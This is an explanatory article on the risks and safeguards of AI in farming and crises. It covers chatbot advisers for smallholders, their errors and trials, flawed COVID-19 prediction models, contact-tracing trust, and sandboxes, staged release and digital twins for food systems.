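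Wu's chatbot carried a similar warning, "AI generation may be incorrect, please verify", according to TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI*. If other courts follow the Hangzhou reasoning, farmers in his position may get no compensation. A court could still expect more care from a chatbot's provider when an answer can destroy a crop, a much greater loss than Liang's. Telling farmers to verify an answer does little to protect those who use a chatbot because they have no officer to ask.

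One solution is for an extension officer to approve each answer, which also makes it clearer who is accountable. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes such a system in Ghana, where an LLM drafts the advice and an officer checks it. The developers surveyed 36 farmers, who strongly agreed that this check increased their trust. Most also estimated that the service had saved much of their crop, but the survey did not measure harvests. A survey of 36 users of one product cannot prove that fully automated advice lacks credibility, although the developers say this one does.

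### Purpose-built advisers

Developers have also tried to reduce errors by building systems specifically for farming. In May 2026 Nanjing Agricultural University launched a crop-protection model with a specialised text collection of more than 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Less than two months before Wu sprayed his field, the World Internet Conference (2026) reported the project leader as saying that general-purpose LLMs give "sometimes risky advice on pesticide use".

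The best-documented chatbot advisers for smallholders are five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, all funded by the Gates Foundation. Collis and colleagues describe them. Suppose a Kenyan farmer phones to ask in Swahili when to plant beans. Software turns the speech into text and translates it into English. The system then fetches a weather forecast and looks up planting advice in a library of vetted documents. An LLM uses these to write an answer, which other software translates into Swahili and reads aloud. The farmer hears it five to eight seconds after asking.

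A chatbot that looks up documents before answering, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation, gives its developers more control over what the LLM uses and a trail to inspect after a mistake. But it may still retrieve the wrong document or invent something, and errors can enter before the LLM receives the question. One service turned the Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom" into "mosquitoes". Translation software has also mistaken spellings of the Hindi word for paddy rice for another word, which it translated as "money".

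FarmerChat, from the non-profit Digital Green, is one of the five. Davis and colleagues say it served 165,000 farmers and gave over 200 million answers in the year to March 2025. That would be more than 1,200 answers per farmer, or over three a day, which is implausible. The developers' earlier paper, *Farmer.Chat* (2024), reported 300,000 questions from 15,000 farmers, or 20 each. Collis and colleagues mention a total of more than 2.2 million. The figure for the year was therefore probably about two million, multiplied by 100 by mistake.

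Human checking may be practical at that scale. At two minutes each, checking 2.2 million answers would take about 37 full-time officers one year, and India alone has about 200,000 public extension agents. Farmers would have to wait for checked answers, but a service could limit the checks to questions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as those about herbicides.

Users seem to like these services. The research company 60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 farmers who used the five advisers and calculated a net promoter score, the share of enthusiastic users minus the share of unenthusiastic ones. The average was 60, compared with 40 for other digital farm services in Bihar and 26 for those in Kenya. But the farmers surveyed were unusually well educated, with 30% reporting a university degree or other higher education, and a third still did not find the information easy to understand.

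Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* cites another finding by 60 Decibels, that 70% of farmers applied FarmerChat's recommendations within 30 days. 60 Decibels used the chatbot's logs to ask farmers about the questions they had asked it, which is better than asking in general terms, but the result still relies on farmers' reports of their own actions. The figure also matters for safety, because if most users follow the chatbot's advice, they will follow some of its mistaken advice too.

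Cost remains an obstacle, as it was in the 2023 test. Half of the surveyed farmers who had not applied the advice said they could not obtain or afford what it required. Pethe gives the example of a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm but recommends a spray she cannot afford. Better models could suggest cheaper treatments where they exist, but many farmers will also need credit or subsidised supplies.

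### Randomised trials

Researchers can test whether chatbots improve harvests through randomised trials, in which they offer a service to some farmers or villages chosen by chance and compare them with the rest. The closest completed evidence comes from older phone services. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, studied 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India and found that phone advice improved their knowledge and practices and modestly raised yields. PxD, the organisation behind the service, reports in *Customized Digital Advice Can Help Farmers Reduce Crop Loss* (2025) that the benefits were largest in areas hit by too much or too little rain.

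Another trial casts doubt on one of the two gains that Tzachor and his co-authors hoped for, personalised advice. In *Impacts of personalized picture-based crop advisories* (2024), Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer report that personalised crop advice did not significantly improve farming outcomes compared with generic advice in India and Kenya. Their service used pictures of crops and was not a chatbot that could ask follow-up questions, so the result does not show whether personalised advice from an LLM would help. It does suggest that generic advice may be a less serious fault than Tzachor and his co-authors assumed in their 2023 paper, at least when the advice is correct and affordable.

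Trials of farm chatbots are still running. Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered a trial that gives the FarmerChat app to half of 600 Kenyan villages and will measure farming practices, production and income until March 2027. Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, plan to follow about 2,600 households in 317 villages until January 2028. A third trial, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, covers 240 maize-growing villages in Nigeria. All its farmers can use the AI tool, so the trial will provide less evidence about whether AI advice is better than none.

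These trials may miss small benefits. The Ethiopian trial can reliably detect a change in farm revenue only if it is about 21% or more, which is a large effect for advice alone. The trials are even less suited to finding rare disasters. In the Ethiopian trial, about 900 households are in the villages where officers will actively introduce farmers to the app. If bad advice ruined the crop of one user in 5,000 each year, the trial would probably record no cases in a season. Combining the chatbots' logs with reports from farmers such as Wu would give a better chance of finding one.

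## Safeguards and simulation: crisis ethics, staged release and digital twins

Trials like those in Kenya and Ethiopia take years, but in an emergency governments want new tools within weeks. Tzachor, Whittlestone and colleagues wrote about this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, two years before the paper on farm AI, in *Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020). They accepted that AI could help save lives, but thought that deploying it quickly raised difficult ethical problems. Their comment is about medicine, but its advice would also apply to a famine, when a government might be tempted to ration grain with untested software.

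### Ethics under time pressure

The comment asks developers to hold a quick foresight exercise to identify what could go wrong, and to check that the system behaves as intended. It also asks for independent oversight for as long as the system is in use. Heaven (2020), in *If AI is going to help us in a crisis*, reports the view of Jess Whittlestone, a co-author of the comment, that ethics should be an ordinary part of making AI, not an afterthought.

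In CSER's *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020), researchers argue that oversight could bring the benefits of AI sooner in a pandemic because people would trust the technology more. They are responding to the objection that oversight takes time and that people can die because of the delay.

Another, simpler reply depends on how many of the tools work. Suppose that a good tool saves 10 lives a week, a bad one causes 5 deaths a week, and either would stay in use for 30 weeks. A four-week review that catches every bad tool loses 40 lives for each good tool it delays and saves 150 for each bad tool it stops. The review therefore saves lives overall unless more than about 79% of the tools are good. But if the bad tools are useless rather than harmful, stopping them saves no lives, while delaying each good tool still loses 40.

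The COVID-19 tools fell far short of 79%. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) reviewed models that diagnosed the disease or predicted its course from chest scans. Of 415 studies that passed a first screening, only 61 passed a quality check, and the reviewers found none of the models fit for clinical use.

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) updated their broader review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, until 2022. In the final version, they assessed 606 models, or tests of models, that predicted who would catch the disease or become seriously ill. They rated 545 (90%) at high risk of bias and 29 (5%) at low risk. Five models predicted adequately in the better studies. Some of the 606 were simple scoring rules that few people would call AI, so the review is evidence about hurried prediction tools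 in general.

Early checks could have caught many of the mistakes. MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021) describes models that learned to recognise children, because the scans without COVID-19 in their training data came from children. Another model learned to associate lying down for a scan with more serious illness. Developers can expose such shortcuts by testing a model on patients from elsewhere. Wynants and colleagues compared models by their C index, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In studies at low risk of bias, scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 when developers tested their own new models, and from 0.56 to 0.78 when researchers tested models on outside data.

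Models trained on better data still needed local checks. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, retrained ten published designs on more than 20,000 X-ray examinations from 25 British hospital centres. The models nearly matched radiologists on British patients but did poorly on X-rays from a hospital in Granada. They also routinely failed on mild cases and on patients with other lung diseases. A crop-disease detector could fail in the same way when a company moves it from Kansas to Kenya.

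This record strongly supports checking that systems work, but it is weaker evidence that skipping the checks killed people. Laure Wynants, the review's lead author, told MIT Technology Review that she feared some tools had harmed patients, but she could not find out which ones hospitals were using. Some hospitals had signed non-disclosure agreements with the vendors. Independent overseers would have needed a legal right to know what hospitals had bought, not just an ethics checklist.

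### Does oversight earn trust?

Greece's border-testing system, Eva, shows that a government can deploy AI quickly and carefully. In the summer of 2020, Greece could test only about 17% of each day's arrivals. Travellers filled in a form before they came, and Eva used recent test results to estimate how common infection was among people from each place. It directed most tests to the groups with the highest estimates and kept some for groups with little test data, to detect new outbreaks. Results came back within 48 hours, and Eva used them to update its estimates.

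Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, calculate that in August and September Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. In a stricter comparison, against rules that used each country's published case, death or positivity rates, Eva found about 1.3 to 1.5 times as many. The researchers designed Eva, so they are not neutral judges of it. They say officials accepted the system because its reasoning was easy to follow. According to Exemplars in Global Health, a public-health research programme, the designers also credited their decision to collect little personal data.

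Eva needed the trust of officials but not of travellers, who had to fill in the form regardless. Contact-tracing apps, which warn people who have been near an infected person, are a better test of public trust because most were voluntary. *Understanding Trust and Changes in Use After a Year* notes that uptake was still low two years into the pandemic. *Facilitators and barriers to the adoption of mHealth apps*, a systematic review, found that worries about privacy and security were the main obstacle.

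Horvath, Banducci and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,500 adults in England three times for *Adoption and continued use of mobile contact tracing technology*. In November 2020, about two months after the National Health Service (NHS) app came out, 41% were using it. People with privacy concerns were less likely to use it. By March 2021, 12% of the November users had stopped, and those who saw too little transparent evidence that the app worked were more likely to stop. Among people who had not used it in November, those who trusted the government were more likely to have started by March.

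These are correlations, but they fit the researchers' claim that trust speeds adoption. Their claim that oversight creates trust has less support. The NHS app matched contacts on users' own phones and shared very little data, but non-users still held false beliefs about who could see the data. Even good safeguards won't speed adoption if the public doesn't know about them or doesn't believe in them. More than a third of non-users also said they had no suitable phone, which is likely to be a bigger obstacle for smallholders than for people in England.

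### Data cooperatives and responsible innovation

The 2022 paper on farm AI proposes safeguards for ordinary times, beginning with data cooperatives, which farmers own and which hold their data and decide who may use it. In the United States, the Ag Data Coalition lets farmers store their records and choose which agencies or researchers can see them, and the Grower Information Services Cooperative pools its members' data and offers them analysis in return. In India, Digital Green was developing a sharing platform, FarmStack. Farmers had therefore tried the idea before Tzachor and his co-authors recommended it, but the paper gives no membership figures and no evidence that members got a better deal.

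The paper acknowledges a conflict between its aims of opening farm data to researchers and making companies that profit from the data pay the farmers. A price high enough to reward farmers could be too high for a charity building a free adviser for cassava growers. One proposed solution is a licence that charges only commercial users. Another is to share data only within groups whose members all benefit, such as smallholders who grow mixed crops. The licence seems better, because outsiders could still use the data to look for errors in other people's models. But someone would have to decide whether a charity that runs its service on a company's model counts as commercial.

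Cooperatives could make shared failures more or less likely. Open data would help small companies compete, so farms would depend on a wider range of products. But competitors that all train their models on the same data may end up with the same errors. This happened with the COVID-19 tools. Wynants told MIT Technology Review that they used almost the same techniques and inputs and made the same mistakes.

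The paper's next proposal is "responsible innovation", an existing approach to new technology that has four parts. The paper lists many measures under each, of which these are the most concrete:

- Anticipation means looking for harm in advance. Research institutes and UN food agencies would run scenario exercises on questions such as what a yield-maximising model does to soil over the long term.
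- Reflexivity means that developers question their own assumptions. Laboratories would employ rural anthropologists and ethicists alongside their engineers.
- Inclusion means giving affected people a say. Organisers would pay random samples of smallholders, including those without internet access, to discuss proposed AI services in small groups.
- Responsiveness means changing course when problems appear. Governments would assess the environmental and social effects of new models and check, for instance, whether they ignore child labour.

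An anthropologist who knew the local farms could well stop a model from treating a family's beans as weeds. These measures are best suited to slow or local harms like this. They would do little about a faulty update that disables every tractor of one make. Engineers are more likely to find that kind of fault by testing.

### Sandboxes and failures that need scale

The paper proposes that developers test farm AI in "digital sandboxes" before wide release. These are supervised, low-risk sites that are part physical and part virtual. Two sites already worked in roughly this way. Hands Free Hectare, at Harper Adams University in England, tests autonomous farm machinery, and an AI laboratory at Makerere University in Uganda works on predicting the spread of plant diseases. Under the proposal, friendly hackers would attack the systems being tested, and developers would share anonymous reports of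 what failed.

A sandbox trial is much more likely to reveal faults that strike farms separately than faults that strike them together. In the earlier example, each of 100 farms has a 5% chance of failure in a season. If the failures are independent, a one-season trial on all 100 has a 99.4% chance of showing at least one. If the farms always fail together, the chance is only 5%, because the trial amounts to a single observation no matter how many farms it includes. Testers would then need 59 seasons for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

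Testers can cause failures deliberately by cutting the connection to a cloud host during harvest, feeding false readings to every soil sensor, or sending a faulty update. This works for any shared fault that somebody thinks to try. The sandbox will mostly miss faults that nobody has imagined, or that arise only when thousands of machines from different makers interact.

Widening a release in stages, as the paper recommends, deals with some of these. If a company sends an update to 500 of its 50,000 tractors and it disables them, the other 49,500 can still bring in the harvest. Staging limits the damage even when nobody foresaw the fault, so it may be the most valuable safeguard in the paper. It works best when faults appear quickly. A fertiliser model would need a full season at each stage, and damage to soil could take several years to show, which is longer than most companies would choose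 to wait.

### Who would pay and who would enforce

A company that delays a product as a precaution loses sales, while most of the benefit of avoiding a regional crop failure goes to other people. The earlier fertiliser example has the same problem. The paper's proposals are therefore mainly for public bodies. It suggests that governments set aside public farmland for sandboxes and temporarily exempt the products on trial from some rules. It does not estimate the cost, and the countries with the most smallholders often have the least money for inspectors.

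An exemption attracts companies only if they would otherwise face strict rules, and few such rules apply to farm AI. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places its main duties on a list of "high-risk" uses. The list includes AI that helps keep supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity safe, but not farming or the food supply. The Act leaves AI safety components in tractors largely to the existing rules on approving farm vehicles. A model that recommends fertiliser would not normally count as high-risk, even if half a country's farms used it. The European Commission can add uses to the list only within areas already on it, so covering farm advice would probably take new legislation. The Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, but companies join them voluntarily.

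The paper compares sandboxes to the safety rules for research on genetically modified organisms. Unlike sandboxes, those rules are mandatory for laboratories, and authorities enforce them.

The strongest measure on the paper's list is a moratorium, a legal pause on a high-risk system while officials assess it. The paper does not specify which body would declare one or what evidence it would need. Its examples of grounds for a pause are ecological: overharvesting, too much fertiliser, and damage to soil microbes over large areas. They do not include dependence on a single supplier, which the paper warns about elsewhere. A regulator could address this risk by, for example, requiring staged updates from any company whose software controls more than a set share of a country's cropland.

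### A digital twin of a cold store

Another safe way to try things out is with a digital twin, a computer model of a physical thing or system that is kept up to date by sensor data. *Transforming agrifood production systems and supply chains with digital twins* (Tzachor, Richards and Jeen, 2022) describes possible uses at five stages of the food supply, from fertiliser factories to shops. The easiest example to follow is the refrigerated chain for fruit, vegetables, dairy, meat and fish.

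Sensors in a cold store measure temperature and humidity, and the digital twin updates to match. The twin also takes in delivery schedules and the carbon intensity of the electricity grid (the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of power). A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns which actions earn the best score, then tests many cooling sequences on the twin. It scores each one on emissions and food quality and recommends the best for the real store.

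In a made-up example, a store that cools steadily uses 50 kilowatt-hours by day, when solar power keeps emissions to 0.1 kg per kilowatt-hour, and 50 at night, when emissions are 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour. It emits 25 kg in total. The agent learns to cool the store harder by day and let the temperature drift up at night, using 85 kilowatt-hours by day and 20 at night. This takes slightly more electricity but emits only 16.5 kg, about a third less.

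The saving carries a risk because the best-scoring plan tends to run close to the limit. Suppose that the food must stay below 5°C and that the plan lets it reach 4.8°C. If the errors in the twin's temperature estimates are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, the food will get too warm about 34% of the time. A plan that peaks at 4°C cuts this to about 2% but gives up some of the saving. An agent can't weigh this trade-off without an estimate of the twin's uncertainty. Tzachor and colleagues call for twins that include explicit uncertainty estimates, and they describe decision-making with such twins as an open problem.

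Missing sensors cause similar trouble, because a twin can predict spoilage only if it tracks the causes, such as temperature, the type of food and its age. Sensors also break, and the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering warns in its account of the paper that an agent acting on false readings is likely to do something unsafe. The hacked refrigeration controllers that showed staff normal temperatures would have given a twin the same false readings. A separate thermometer on a different network would be a cheap defence against this.

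Tzachor and colleagues also worry about human mistakes, such as a small error in the code that schedules repairs to an irrigation system, which could lead to a failed crop. They also expect food to spoil immediately if a cooling unit that works in Fahrenheit is joined to a chain that works in Celsius. The food would probably freeze, because a unit told to hold 4 degrees would aim for 4°F, or about −16°C. That would ruin lettuce, but an engineer should find the fault on the first day in a sandbox, since any sensibly written program would flag a fridge reading of 39 degrees. A sensor that reads one degree too low is more dangerous because its readings look normal.

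The paper is a short commentary with no results from a working food twin. Its authors doubt that the market will produce the most useful twins. A supermarket has reason to pay for a twin that cuts its electricity bill, but a twin that sends surplus food to soup kitchens earns nobody a profit. They want public money for open data, sensors and training, with priority for lower-middle-income countries, where more food spoils.

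### Twins of societies and ecosystems

In *Potential and limitations of digital twins to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals*, Tzachor, Sabri and colleagues (2022) are more cautious about twins of systems much larger than a cold store, including cities and ecosystems. A cold store is enclosed and has one owner and a temperature that everyone can agree on. Sabri and two other co-authors are from outside the food field, and the paper's best example is a twin of Fishermans Bend, an urban redevelopment area in Melbourne, for which more than 20 public bodies have shared data.

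The first difficulty is a lack of data. According to the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Digital Twins*, a twin cannot stay up to date unless someone monitors the ecosystem accurately in real time, and most farmland soil is not monitored this way. In a summary for CSER, Tzachor also notes that simulations of systems with many changing parts can be inaccurate. People make this worse by reacting to forecasts. If a national twin predicts a maize shortage and farmers respond by planting more maize, the extra planting will make the forecast wrong.

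Someone also has to choose what the twin should maximise. The managers of a cold store can agree on fresh food and low emissions, but in a river basin, the plan that produces the most grain may leave too little water for a fishery. Sensor data can't show whose interest should come first. Tzachor and his co-authors recommend involving a wider range of people in the design, much as the farm AI paper does.

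Large digital twins could still help with the failures that a sandbox misses. A simulation can run a million farms, all using the same software, through thousands of seasons in an afternoon and show how much grain a country would need to store. But the result would depend on the correlation between the farms' failures, which the modeller has to supply and can get only from records of failures on real farms.
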